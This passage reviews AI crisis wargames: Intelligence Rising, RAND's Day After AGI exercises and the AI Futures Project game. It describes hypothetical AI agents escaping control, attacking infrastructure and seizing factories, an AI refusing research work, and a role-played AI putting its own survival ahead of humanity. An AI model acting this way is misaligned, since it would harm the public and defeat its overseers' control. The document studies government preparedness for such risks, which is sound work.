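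Running the game made the facilitators considerably more worried about a war over AI. They came to think that a country falling behind might see a rival's deployment as a threat to its existence, and feel justified in attacking first. They propose an agreement, made well in advance, that whoever develops radically transformative AI will leave other states their autonomy and values. They are not sure how it would work. A country that developed the AI first could break its promise, and preventing this would require inspectors to examine each side's most secret technology.

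They also grew more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially if such an agreement protected Western states. All three live in Britain or the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. Their views shifted because players in the role of the Chinese government tended to take AI safety seriously, at least as seriously as the American players did, so the games that China won often had less risk of catastrophe.

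The study's weakest inference is about how the Chinese government would behave. The people who played that government were mostly Americans and Europeans, many of them students, who already cared about AI safety. Their play shows that such people find a careful Beijing believable, but it is almost no evidence of what Beijing would do.

Other changes in the facilitators' views depend less on who was playing. They now doubt that information and lobbying are enough to change how companies and governments behave, and would rather change their incentives. They also take luck more seriously. They compare the game's dice rolls to the Cold War decisions of Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, two Soviet officers who probably each prevented a nuclear war. Finally, they found that the game's "sped-up" technological progress was more accurate than their own forecasts, which is a rare check of the game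 against reality, though it doesn't test how people behave.

It is hard to know how much of this came from the game. During the same four years, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many people who never played Intelligence Rising became more worried about an AI race.

The facilitators nevertheless draw policy advice from it, including that governments should prepare options for nationalising AI companies before they need them. Gruetzemacher told Axios in March 2025 that players sometimes still prioritise safety when they treat it as part of national security. He also said he would like to show the game to members of the Trump administration to help them see the need for some coordination on AI development.

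Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of the study's weaknesses. The same three people designed the game, ran it and wrote about it, and they accept that they pushed the stories in particular directions, sometimes deliberately and sometimes without meaning to. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and their players were mostly young, educated and well off. The game gives the leading roles to giant companies and includes start-ups only as occasional shocks, although start-ups were producing much of the best AI by 2024. The authors would like other teams to build and run their own AI games so that people can compare the results.

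### What players took away

The facilitators believe the game can change players' minds a great deal. In their experience, people who arrived with firm expectations about AI left less certain of them. Players also became more willing to discuss radical change and more aware of how much depends on cybersecurity and computing power. They often resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators cite the East India Company as a precedent.

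These impressions come from talking to players during and just after games. CSER says one of the game's purposes is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible. If players leave finding them more plausible, the game has achieved that purpose, whether or not the players are right.

More careful evidence has been expected for some time. CSER says that academic papers drawing on its surveys of players will appear "shortly", and *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) also mentions further papers on the game. Lara Mani, a CSER researcher, has worked on the question too. Her research has used role-playing games to raise awareness of AI safety and ethics, according to her profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a separate study of players, based on surveys and interviews.

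No results seem to have come out by December 2026, so nobody outside the project can tell how many players changed their minds, whether the change lasted, or whether the people from the four AI companies did anything differently back at work.

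## A rogue AI attack before a simulated National Security Council

A third of the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency were current or former US officials, including everyone in one of the four groups, whereas few government officials seem to have played Intelligence Rising. Smith and colleagues found that the players' advice to the president depended above all on whom they blamed for the cyberattack, because the measures they wanted against China would have made it very hard to stop a rogue AI.

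### A two-hour committee meeting

The other exercises in RAND's Day After AGI series follow roughly the same two-hour, two-turn format as Robot Insurgency, and players don't have to prepare. The designers kept the time commitment small so they could gather ideas from people with a wide range of careers.

The role-play is light too. Players represent their department's interests on the Principals Committee, but they don't have to stick to them rigidly or imitate anyone who has held the post. In some other sessions in the series, players drop the roles and draw on their own experience.

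The players' imaginary staff supply courses of action, which the committee discusses before recommending one to the president. This is fairly realistic, since cabinet members usually choose among options that other people have written. It also gives the designers a lot of influence over what the players talk about.

The notetaker listens for issues, capabilities and playbooks, and one remark can produce all three. If a player asks whether the government could switch off delivery robots in one city, the notetaker might record an issue (nobody knows what the government can switch off), a capability (a means of doing it) and a playbook (a plan for when to do it). Smith and colleagues identify seven issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks, but the lists overlap, and shutting down machines appears on all three.

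### The attack

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and the computers that control water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. An intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world but doesn't identify who is responsible. The committee still has to decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

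The committee meets again a week later in the story, after investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. In at least two of the four runs, players also went back to the time before the attack and discussed what might have prevented it.

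The designers combined a large AI-enabled cyberattack with a loss of control because a rogue AI would, at least at first, have to act through computer networks. They emphasised loss of control because people often describe the potential harm as very large, though they say it is unclear how such a crisis would arise. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a scenario, but it doesn't make the scenario likely.

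Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, complains that news media treat crisis scenarios as evidence of the threats they describe. Lawson is criticizing AI companies' exercises, but traces them back to RAND's cyber exercises of the 1990s, one of which imagined devastating Iranian cyberattacks. By October 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, and Lawson judged cyberattacks the least effective of Iran's responses so far. RAND makes a more modest claim for its AI series, and Girven describes the goal as preparedness, not prediction. An exercise can reveal a missing plan even if the crisis never happens, though officials still need some idea of how likely the crisis is to decide how much to spend on the plan.

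### Who sat on the committee

Smith and colleagues divide the players into four categories. "Principals" are people who have held senior government posts, including former deputy secretaries.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
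| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The 50 players were 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts from RAND and other research organisations. All 11 players in the fourth run were officials. The other three runs had six officials among 39 players, and nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts.

When the same point came up in all four runs, both a group of officials and a group of mostly junior researchers had raised it. The point may be strong, or the scenario may have made it hard to miss. For points that came up in only one or two runs, Smith and colleagues don't say which runs they were, so readers can't tell whether the points came from people who had worked in government or people who had studied it.

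The officials came from the intelligence agencies and the departments of Defense, State, the Treasury and Commerce. RAND first looked for people whose offices dealt with AI policy. It then added people from agencies that AGI might affect, people who had shown an interest in AI, and people recommended by other invitees or RAND's experts. Some, but not all, had technical expertise. Even so, the players had probably thought more about rogue AI than a typical cabinet would have.

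None of the four categories covers people from AI companies, power companies or robot manufacturers, and nobody played the Chinese government. The players' plans relied on all of them to cooperate.

### Why so much waited on attribution

In every run, the players spent part of the first turn on attribution, discussing who had likely carried out the attack, and their advice differed sharply depending on the answer.

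| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | Role for China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread further | Necessary partner |

The responses conflict mostly over China, although Smith and colleagues describe them as mutually exclusive. A coalition against terrorists could also help lock down networks, but the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing to cooperate closely on a rogue AI.

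Whether the players have to wait for proof depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose they think China is responsible with probability *p*, and they must either confront China or cooperate with it. Let *A* be the harm from confronting an innocent China and *B* the harm from cooperating with a guilty one. Confrontation has the lower expected harm only if *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *B*).

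If confronting an innocent China and cooperating with a guilty one are equally harmful, the committee should confront China once it thinks China is more likely than not to be guilty. If confronting an innocent China is nine times as harmful, perhaps because it could start a war while the agents keep spreading, the threshold rises to 90%, and a committee that was 60% sure of China's guilt should begin by cooperating. The factor of nine is hypothetical, and real officials would disagree about it, but a group that agreed on the relative harms could choose a first step without knowing who was responsible.

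The players also looked for "no-regret" measures, which they would take whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. "No-regret" is a slight overstatement, since isolating a data centre also cuts off the hospitals and banks that use it. But the players could begin a substantial part of the response before they knew who was responsible.

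Worried that more attacks might be coming, all four groups leaned toward aggressive and disruptive measures. A group that held back from retaliating because it was unsure who was responsible could therefore still shut down much of its own economy to guard against another attack.

Even after learning that AI agents were responsible, players still wanted to know where the agents came from, who owned them, and whether they had been released by accident. An attack by an agent that had escaped from a Chinese laboratory would be both a rogue AI attack and, in a sense, a Chinese one. The United States would need China's help while suspecting that China had caused the problem.

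### What the players found missing

Many players thought the government's existing capabilities were inadequate against the attack in the first turn, and that an effective response to the agents in the second turn might be nearly impossible.

| Runs in which it came up | Subject |
| --- | --- |
| All four | Who was responsible, and faster analysis to find out; the risk of more attacks; shutting down selected machines; striking back at the agents; backups for critical infrastructure; cooperation with other countries, including China; using AI for cyberdefence |
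| Two | The public's reaction and what to tell people; security and civil rights problems with shutdown switches |
| One | Communications that the agents had compromised; attack analysis as part of a wider investment in cyberdefence |
| Number not reported | The agents' motives; economic side effects of emergency measures; deterring other states; rules of engagement |

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and protect critical infrastructure by disconnecting it. They doubted that the government could do this selectively, or even carry out a general shutdown. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which didn't show what to unplug first. The government would also need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad.

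One proposal was to build shutdown switches into the machines. Players in two runs raised concerns about security and civil rights, and some thought the switches would have to be physical in case an attacker had already taken over the software. If the government could stop every driverless car with a switch, anyone who gained control of that switch could do the same.

The players' second major request was a way to analyse AI models quickly. They wanted to capture a copy of the agents, study how they worked and look for countermeasures. Most of this expertise is in private companies, so some players proposed a partnership with AI laboratories, while others proposed a team inside government. A partnership would probably be quicker to set up. But the company best able to analyse the agents might be the one that made them, and it would have reasons to play down its mistakes.

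Only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. All the groups recommended coordinating with companies, foreign governments and civil society, which would be difficult without working phones or trustworthy email. Several of the more popular proposals would fail without secure communications. The number of runs in which a point came up is therefore a poor measure of its importance.

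The players wanted Washington and Beijing to set up a private back channel, before any crisis, for discussing a rogue AI, so that both governments would already be familiar with the danger. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage while the United States was distracted. These aims could easily conflict, since sending warships toward Taiwan would make it harder to ask Beijing for help.

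The two groups that discussed the public worried about panic. They agreed that the government needed a plan for communicating with the public, but disagreed about what to ask people to do. Some players favoured something like wartime civil defence, in which civilians might even destroy dangerous machines. Others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

In the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. The options ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to much more destructive measures. Players also asked for rules of engagement, meaning guidance on when and how to use force, because existing rules didn't cover software that nobody commanded. In every run, at least some players argued that defending against AI would require AI, so they wanted a plan for continuing to develop it during an attack. Doing so would require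 some of the data centres that others wanted to isolate.

### What AI added to an old problem

RAND's 1995 exercises on information warfare raised several of the same concerns without any AI. Molander and colleagues concluded that the United States might not know when an attack was under way, who was attacking or how. Participants liked the organisers' idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a basic set of systems and procedures that would keep the country functioning. This is similar to the backups that players wanted in 2025.

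The two sets of players differed more on shutdowns. In 1995, participants broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not be an effective defence, and some doubted that it was possible in a crisis. The 2025 players shared that doubt but wanted the capability anyway. The scenario may explain the difference, since disconnecting machines makes more sense when the attacker is spreading from one machine to the next.

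In a summary of the 1995 exercises, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*, warned that failing to distinguish attacks from accidents could make military responses very cautious. Three wargames at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, offer some support. Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, published in 2025, describe how senior experts played a Principals Committee facing a cyberattack by Russia, China or Iran. The scenarios varied how sure the players could be of the culprit:

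- *Russia.* An attack on the power grid left millions without heat and indirectly caused a few deaths. Private security firms disagreed about who was responsible, and US intelligence agencies had not reached a conclusion.
- *China.* An attack on a Chicago water plant poisoned thousands of people while China was blockading Taiwan. The intelligence agencies blamed China with low confidence.
- *Iran.* An attack breached the Hoover Dam and killed thousands. The intelligence agencies blamed Iran with high confidence.

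Players hesitated in the Russian and Chinese scenarios and immediately favoured military action in the Iranian one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of certainty, because the death toll and the strength of the opponent also differed. Harding and colleagues would like to run more games that vary these factors separately.

Some players in the Russian scenario were willing to blame Moscow before they had proof. In the Chinese scenario, the threat to Taiwan seemed to make players less inclined to question who had poisoned the water. If officials rely on the political context when they lack evidence, a rogue AI attack during a dispute over Taiwan would be particularly dangerous, because China would be the obvious suspect despite being innocent, and Washington would need its help more than any other country's.

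Robot Insurgency adds problems that are rarer in the older exercises. Officials had to guess the software's aims, work out how to study a copy of it, and consider allying with a rival government against it. These problems are more informative about AI than the need to identify the attacker, which almost any anonymous cyberattack would create.

### How much the script decided

Designers can remove the question of attribution from an exercise. *How to Run a Cyber War…Game*, a guide from the security news outlet The Cipher Brief, describes attribution as one of the easiest ways to distract players. The guide's exercises stated that the intelligence agencies had high confidence in their findings, so the teams could focus on how to respond.

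RAND, by contrast, withheld the culprit's identity and made handling that uncertainty one of the first turn's decisions, so any group would be expected to discuss who was responsible. The players' belief that the best responses were incompatible is better evidence than that discussion, because it required them to think through what each response would involve. But the courses of action from their imaginary staff may have encouraged them to treat the options as alternatives.

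The script also seems to have pointed toward AI early on. In Smith and colleagues' summary of the first turn, the government is already considering military options against suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems "to contain AI agents", a week before anyone confirms that such agents are responsible. The players had also come to an exercise about AGI. A real committee might take much longer to think of a rogue AI, and might be moving against China by then. If shutdowns were part of the scenario from the start, it is also unsurprising that all four groups discussed them.

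The designers fixed the second turn in advance, so the agents would have spread around the world a week later even if a group had spent the first turn isolating data centres and strengthening defences. Players concluded that preparation before the crisis was crucial. That may well be true, but the designers had also chosen how fast the agents would spread, and with slower agents the same players might have put more faith in a quick response.

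The agents' silence also limited the exercise. They made no demands, threats or false reassurances, so the players never had to decide whether to negotiate with them or believe them. Players responded by asking for a better understanding of a rogue AI's motives and psychology, and of how to communicate with it. Agents that talked might have exposed disagreements, for example between officials who wanted to bargain for time and those who thought any conversation would help the agents.

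The scenario and the staff's courses of action both changed slightly between runs, but Smith and colleagues don't say how. If the designers added an idea from the first run to the options for later ones, the later groups' interest in it would not be independent support.

None of the four runs tested whether what players asked for would work. A rapid analysis team might quickly give the wrong answer, and Beijing might not answer a call. Smith and colleagues suggest that future players could be able to attribute the attack quickly, face a version with better-protected infrastructure, or criticise playbooks that RAND had already written. Giving players quick attribution would be a useful check on the main finding, provided that similar groups also played without it. If players who knew the culprit within minutes still couldn't agree on what to do about China, attribution would not have been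 their main obstacle.

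## RAND's other Day After AGI scenarios

RAND's other scenarios keep the two-hour format of Robot Insurgency but change the crisis, and sometimes the kind of player. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted to confront China if it had launched the cyberattack and to work with it if a rogue AI had. In the other scenarios, players who faced a Chinese AI programme disagreed about whether to race China or come to terms with it, and players who faced a pandemic still had to think about deterring other countries. These scenarios therefore don't support a general rule that people confront states and cooperate against machines or diseases.

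| Scenario | Crisis | Runs | Who took part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two Moonshots | China pursues AGI, then a US company says it has built it | 6 | Players advising the US president |
| Viral Uplift | An AI-generated virus causes a pandemic | 10 | 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts |
| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | AGI disrupts the economy and society | 26 in all | People from government, business and civil society |
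| European exercises | Criminals exploit an AI model that the government has backed | 3 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each |

### Race China or come to terms with it

In the first turn of Two Moonshots, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to pursue a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support, saying it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI.

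Girven, whose team runs the series, describes the first turn a little differently, with China announcing the programme. A government might announce an impossible deadline to impress its rivals, so a decision that spies had uncovered would be better evidence of what Beijing intended, though neither would show that China could meet the deadline.

Both turns rest on technical claims. Predd and colleagues say players had to decide whether China's timetable was believable and whether the American company had built what it said it had. The company had a reason to exaggerate because it wanted help. Players therefore wanted the government to develop its own understanding of advanced AI at home and abroad. They also wanted a framework for dealing with AI companies that would allow closer collaboration as the technology became more powerful.

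When players discussed what was slowing the companies down, they often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also saw a chance to give AI laboratories proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. These measures, particularly sharing the data, would be hard to reverse if the company's claim turned out to be false.

Players disagreed mainly over how to deal with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players' views on what the first country to build AGI would gain, and whether the gain would last, also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but could make a confrontation with China more dangerous.

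An example with invented numbers shows how these judgements interact. Suppose racing makes it 30 percentage points more likely that the United States, rather than China, builds AGI first, and there is a 50% chance that being first brings a lasting advantage. Racing then lowers the chance of a lasting Chinese advantage by 15 points. If it also raises the chance of a catastrophe for humanity by 5 points, racing is worthwhile only for someone who thinks a lasting Chinese advantage would be more than a third as bad as the catastrophe.

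If there is a 10% chance that the advantage would last, racing lowers the chance of a lasting Chinese advantage by only 3 points. Racing is then worthwhile only for someone who thinks a lasting Chinese advantage would be worse than the catastrophe. Players asked for a quick way to assess whether AGI would bring a durable advantage. Such an assessment could change people's recommendations without changing their values, but it would do less to settle a disagreement over whether racing adds 5 or 20 points of catastrophic risk.

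Players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. This is risky because the most drastic advice relied most heavily on claims about AI that the players had no good way to verify, and bypassing those procedures would remove some of officials' chances to check them.

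The order of the turns may also have affected the advice. Players learned about China's 12-month programme before they heard from the American company, so they had China's deadline in mind when they considered the company's request. A group that heard the company's claim first might have been more suspicious of it, or seen less need to hurry because the United States already appeared to be ahead.

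### An escaped virus and a race for weapons

In Viral Uplift, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, which causes a global pandemic, while several states and non-state groups race to acquire similar weapons. The ten exercises averaged about 12 players each.

Shenk and colleagues found that players' advice consistently depended on their answers to four questions:

- Does AI make existing biological threats somewhat worse, or does it change them fundamentally?
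- Is it more useful to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people who might misuse them?
- At what point should the United States threaten or take action against a rival, and how far should it go?
- How much scientific and commercial progress is worth giving up for security?

The first two questions are closely connected. Imagine that ten groups in the world could make such a weapon, and that each has a 2% chance of using one in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If AI doubles each group's chance, that chance rises to about 34%, which is serious, but intelligence agencies still have only ten groups to watch. If AI instead leaves each group's chance at 2% but increases the number of groups to 100, the chance of an attack is about 87%. Agencies would probably not know who many of the groups were, so restricting the models would look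 more attractive.

That argument assumes that restrictions work, but the exercises suggested that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible, according to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of Shenk and colleagues. Players consistently preferred to build resilience through medical countermeasures, better threat detection, and partnerships between government and companies. They still debated whether to restrict access to AI or pursue malicious users, and the summary describes both as necessary.

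The scenario may have encouraged that answer, because the players faced both an accident and a deliberate arms race. Pursuing malicious users would not have stopped an accidental release, and restricting models would do little about a weapons programme that already had what it needed. A scenario with only one of these problems would better test which approach players preferred.

The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted to monitor the spread of AI-enabled weapons and strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence. A divided group can easily agree on biological surveillance because it helps against an accident or an attack, whether or not the culprits used AI. Anyone preparing for a natural pandemic would want it too, so we can learn little about AI from its popularity. Monitoring who is acquiring the weapons is more specific to the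 scenario, and probably harder.

Some players in Two Moonshots wanted to counter China's progress, while the other scenario led to doubts about containment. Some of this difference in advice may be due to timing, because the two scenarios begin at different stages of AI's spread. A government might be able to slow a $200 billion project that still needs money, chips and staff, but unable to withdraw a dangerous capability once many groups have it.

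### When the government has backed the company

RAND has also used the method in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In total, between 45 and 60 officials took part, compared with 17 current or former officials in the four runs of Robot Insurgency.

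The officials played members of a national cabinet. In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large numbers of cyberattacks. The government has publicly supported and funded the company that developed it. In the second turn, a competitor's open-weight model appears with the same capabilities and few safety constraints. Anyone can download its weights and run it. A government can pressure FlowGPT's developer, but it can't recall copies of the competitor's model from thousands of computers.

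The officials spent much of the discussion debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. Without agreed criteria, this took up time they could have used to respond. They wanted governments to decide beforehand what would make an AI incident a national emergency. The problem was less prominent in Robot Insurgency, where the attack had killed 26 people before the game began. A growing number of criminal attacks has no such obvious starting point.

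The officials also found it awkward to act against a company that their own government had promoted. Doing so would mean admitting a failure of oversight and accepting the political and economic consequences of damaging a strategic asset. They couldn't reliably assess the model's risks themselves, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them.

The Two Moonshots players could easily have created this problem for a future American government. If Washington gives an AI company money, energy and classified data because it fears China, it will later have a harder time restricting the company's products. Shamir and colleagues point to a partial remedy, which is to use public funding and government purchasing as leverage to obtain information from developers. A government would do well to settle the terms for sharing that information before it pays, when it has the most leverage.

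Opinions differed on how to protect vulnerable systems, and proposals ranged from restricting access to FlowGPT to staging simulated attacks on critical infrastructure. Access restrictions became much less useful in the second turn, because criminals could switch to the open-weight model. Suppose blocking FlowGPT would stop 80% of attacks if criminals had no alternative. If nine in ten of the criminals it stopped could switch, the block would prevent only 8% of attacks, and legitimate users would still lose access. Finding and repairing weak systems would help whichever model the criminals used.

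The officials couldn't decide which of their countries' systems to protect first because they had no baseline assessment of how exposed those systems were. They wanted regular reviews of cyberdefence. They also wanted to give specific, practical information to the people and organisations most at risk, rather than issue broad warnings or stay silent. The two Robot Insurgency groups that discussed public communication didn't agree on anything as precise, though the European scenario was also less frightening.

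They also had to decide how widely to share intelligence about the attacks. Sharing it only with a few trusted allies would make leaks less likely, but sharing it more widely, possibly even with potential adversaries, would help more countries defend themselves against criminals who cross borders. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, so the officials wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly. Some of the discussion was more hopeful, and was about using the attention and money that a crisis brings to build better institutions.

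### Players from outside government

RAND's Business and Civil Society scenario, which it reported on in November 2026, involves people whose organisations would have to live through an AI crisis but could not direct the government's response. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) combines it with another scenario, Economic Crisis. The 26 runs took place between April 2025 and May 2026 and deal with a period in which the economy, public acceptance of institutions and technical control of AI might all break down.

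Players in nearly every run warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs very quickly and overwhelm the programmes that support people out of work. The main conclusion is that the disruption could outpace every tool the US government now has. The players' agreement is good evidence that people from different backgrounds consider existing safety nets too weak for such a shock. But they were responding to scenarios about profound economic disruption, so their agreement is much weaker evidence about how fast AI will replace workers.

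In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) ask what businesses and civil society could do under existing law and market conditions. They draw on published research, interviews and five RAND tabletop exercises, and propose three roles.

The first is managing the technical risks of AI. Companies that develop advanced AI, provide its computing infrastructure or use it for high-risk purposes could set up separate risk teams, with a formal route for raising urgent problems. They could also write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Smaller companies could start by putting a named executive in charge, listing where they use AI, sorting those uses by risk, and making sure a person can override important automated decisions.

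Large customers, investors and insurers could also make safety profitable by favouring developers with good safety practices. An insurer can refuse to cover a hospital's AI system without waiting for Congress to pass a law, but it would need a way to tell safe systems from unsafe ones. European officials lacked that ability in their exercises, and a small insurer is unlikely to have more technical expertise than a national government.

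Finally, Cibralic and colleagues suggest that employers, unions, charities and community groups could help people cope with the changes by planning for job losses, retraining workers, strengthening communities against economic shocks and providing credible information about AI. These measures are very different from the shutdown switches and rules of engagement requested in Robot Insurgency.

The evidence can't establish that executives and civic leaders see AI crises as economic and social problems while officials see them as security problems, because the scenarios differed. RAND's security scenarios put players in a meeting about what the president should do, and the economic scenarios present them with economic disruption. Officials might also have talked about unemployment if the crisis had been about jobs. The 26 economic runs also included people from government, so their combined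 findings don't reflect only the private sector.

Cibralic and colleagues also set out to find ways in which businesses and civil society could help, so their specific proposals are more informative than their conclusion that these groups are well suited to helping. The exercises were only one of three sources for the proposals, which are therefore not simply a record of decisions that players made under pressure. Comparing executives with officials directly would require both groups to play the same scenario with the same options.

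### Does the adversary determine the response?

Robot Insurgency is the best evidence that the culprit's identity affects how players want to treat China. The same people considered several possible culprits in one session, and their preference changed with the culprit, so differences between groups can't explain the change. However, the players only described what they would do about each suspect and did not have to carry it out.

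In Two Moonshots, by contrast, every player faced the same Chinese programme, but some wanted to compete harder and others wanted an understanding with Beijing, largely because they held different beliefs about AGI. In both scenarios, players were more willing to work with China when they saw a danger that threatened China too, whether a network of rogue agents or AGI itself.

This explanation fits Viral Uplift fairly well. A pandemic endangers everyone, which gives governments a reason to cooperate, but a rival state's new biological weapon endangers that state's enemies. Players had to deal with both, so they discussed deterrence as well as public health.

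Players can also cooperate with a state while being aggressive toward something else. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted both to strike back at the AI agents and to get foreign help. Asking whether players became "more aggressive" can hide that they proposed different actions toward different targets.

A more basic weakness of the comparison between scenarios is that several things change at once. Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift have different adversaries, subjects and players, and the courses of action that the players' imaginary staff supply presumably differ too. Beijing also never reacts to a group's decisions, so players can recommend cooperation or confrontation without learning the consequences of either.

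RAND could run enough exercises to separate some of these influences. Comparing two adversaries, two kinds of player and two sets of options would require eight combinations, or 32 runs if each were played four times. RAND had completed more runs than that by October 2025. The experiment would still be small, but a large difference between officials and executives, for example, would be much easier to interpret.

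### What hundreds of runs can add

Girven's figures for October 2025 are 52 runs and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to 13 or 14 players per two-hour session. There were nine scenarios, so each was run fewer than six times on average. In one of them, Cyber Surprise, China gains an AI advantage in cyber operations. RAND published its report on that scenario in March 2026.

The page of RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* mentions "hundreds" of simulations. If these are the same kind of session, the programme has grown a great deal since. The reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and the two economic scenarios cover 46 runs between them, which is less than a quarter of the total if "hundreds" means at least 200.

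Many of the other runs may never have been meant to produce a report. RAND says the simulations prepare policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners for disruption by advanced AI. A session can do that without adding to published research.

For research, the clearest benefit of repeating a scenario is drawing out ideas that only some groups have. If one group in four would think of a particular problem, it has a 68% chance of coming up at least once in four runs and a 94% chance in ten. A rare idea can be important, like the warning from a single Robot Insurgency group that the agents would have compromised telecommunications. Extra runs don't correct a bias that every run shares, though. If the staff's options omit a good response, every group may overlook it.

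Smith and colleagues planned to look for trends once they had enough runs of a single scenario, and only then to judge which policies were best. They said they might also compare scenarios. Girven promised a synthesis across the series with practical recommendations. Sytsma's report brings together two related scenarios, but RAND does not seem to have published a similar synthesis of the security scenarios as of December 2026.

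A synthesis of the reports should at least note that players in Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and the European exercises all wanted governments to be able to assess AI systems for themselves. Governments needed this ability for different reasons, because the company in Two Moonshots would benefit from exaggerating what its AI could do, while FlowGPT's developer would benefit from playing down the risks. A government that learned only to be sceptical of impressive claims would be poorly prepared for a company that insisted its model was harmless.

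Lawson's complaint that people mistake crisis scenarios for evidence of a threat applies to the whole series, and so does RAND's answer that it is trying to prepare people, not predict events. But Girven goes further, claiming that the runs are a growing body of evidence about how people reason under uncertainty, including how the quality of their decisions changes as technology speeds up. To measure that change, researchers would need a standard for a good decision and comparable groups facing faster and slower crises. The reports are more convincing as collections of problems and proposals than as evidence about decision-making.

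Funding is another possible source of bias. The donors behind Robot Insurgency included Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, both of whom have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations, but donors could still affect which crises get rehearsed by funding some subjects and not others. RAND paid for the report on the two economic scenarios from its own resources, which include unrestricted gifts and investment income.

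## The AI Futures Project's game, in which someone plays the AI

The AI Futures Project runs a game in which one player plays the AI systems and may secretly be working against everyone else. The project is a non-profit forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Its best-known work is AI 2027, a scenario in which AI does more and more of the work of improving AI and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. The game starts partway through that scenario and lets the players try for a different ending. The organisers sum up more than 30 games in a few sentences, so most of what outsiders know comes from players who wrote about their own sessions.

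### How a game runs

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists the game as four hours long, with eight to 14 players, though at least one player recalls a session of more than six hours. The roles include the US president, the Chinese government and the leading AI companies. Some games add Europe or US allies, and one player may represent everyone who works on AI safety.

The story opens in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen the AI's weights and is running its own copy. The organisers start there because it is the last point in their scenario that they consider anything like a robust prediction. They think governments are unlikely to step in before then, and that no company's security is likely to keep China out. They expect governments to consider extreme measures after April 2027, and from that point the players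 decide what happens.

It is a sensible place to hand over, but it means no group can test whether an earlier law or better security would have helped.

*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (Steven Adler, 2025) describes 30-minute rounds that each cover a few months. The AI becomes more capable every round, at the pace AI 2027 forecasts, unless somebody does something drastic. In one game missiles destroyed data centres, and in another the AI refused to do the research. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, teams have to earn each advance with researchers and dice.

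This schedule leaves governments few chances to act. One variant began about nine months before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If each round covers three months, players have three rounds before that point, and a treaty that took two rounds to negotiate would leave only one to carry it out.

### Playing the AI

The AI player begins by rolling dice for the AI's values. Adler's roll produced an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. Other rolls produce an aligned AI, whose goals are the ones people would want it to have, a misaligned AI, or some mixture. The dice reflect the organisers' view, which Adler shares, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended.

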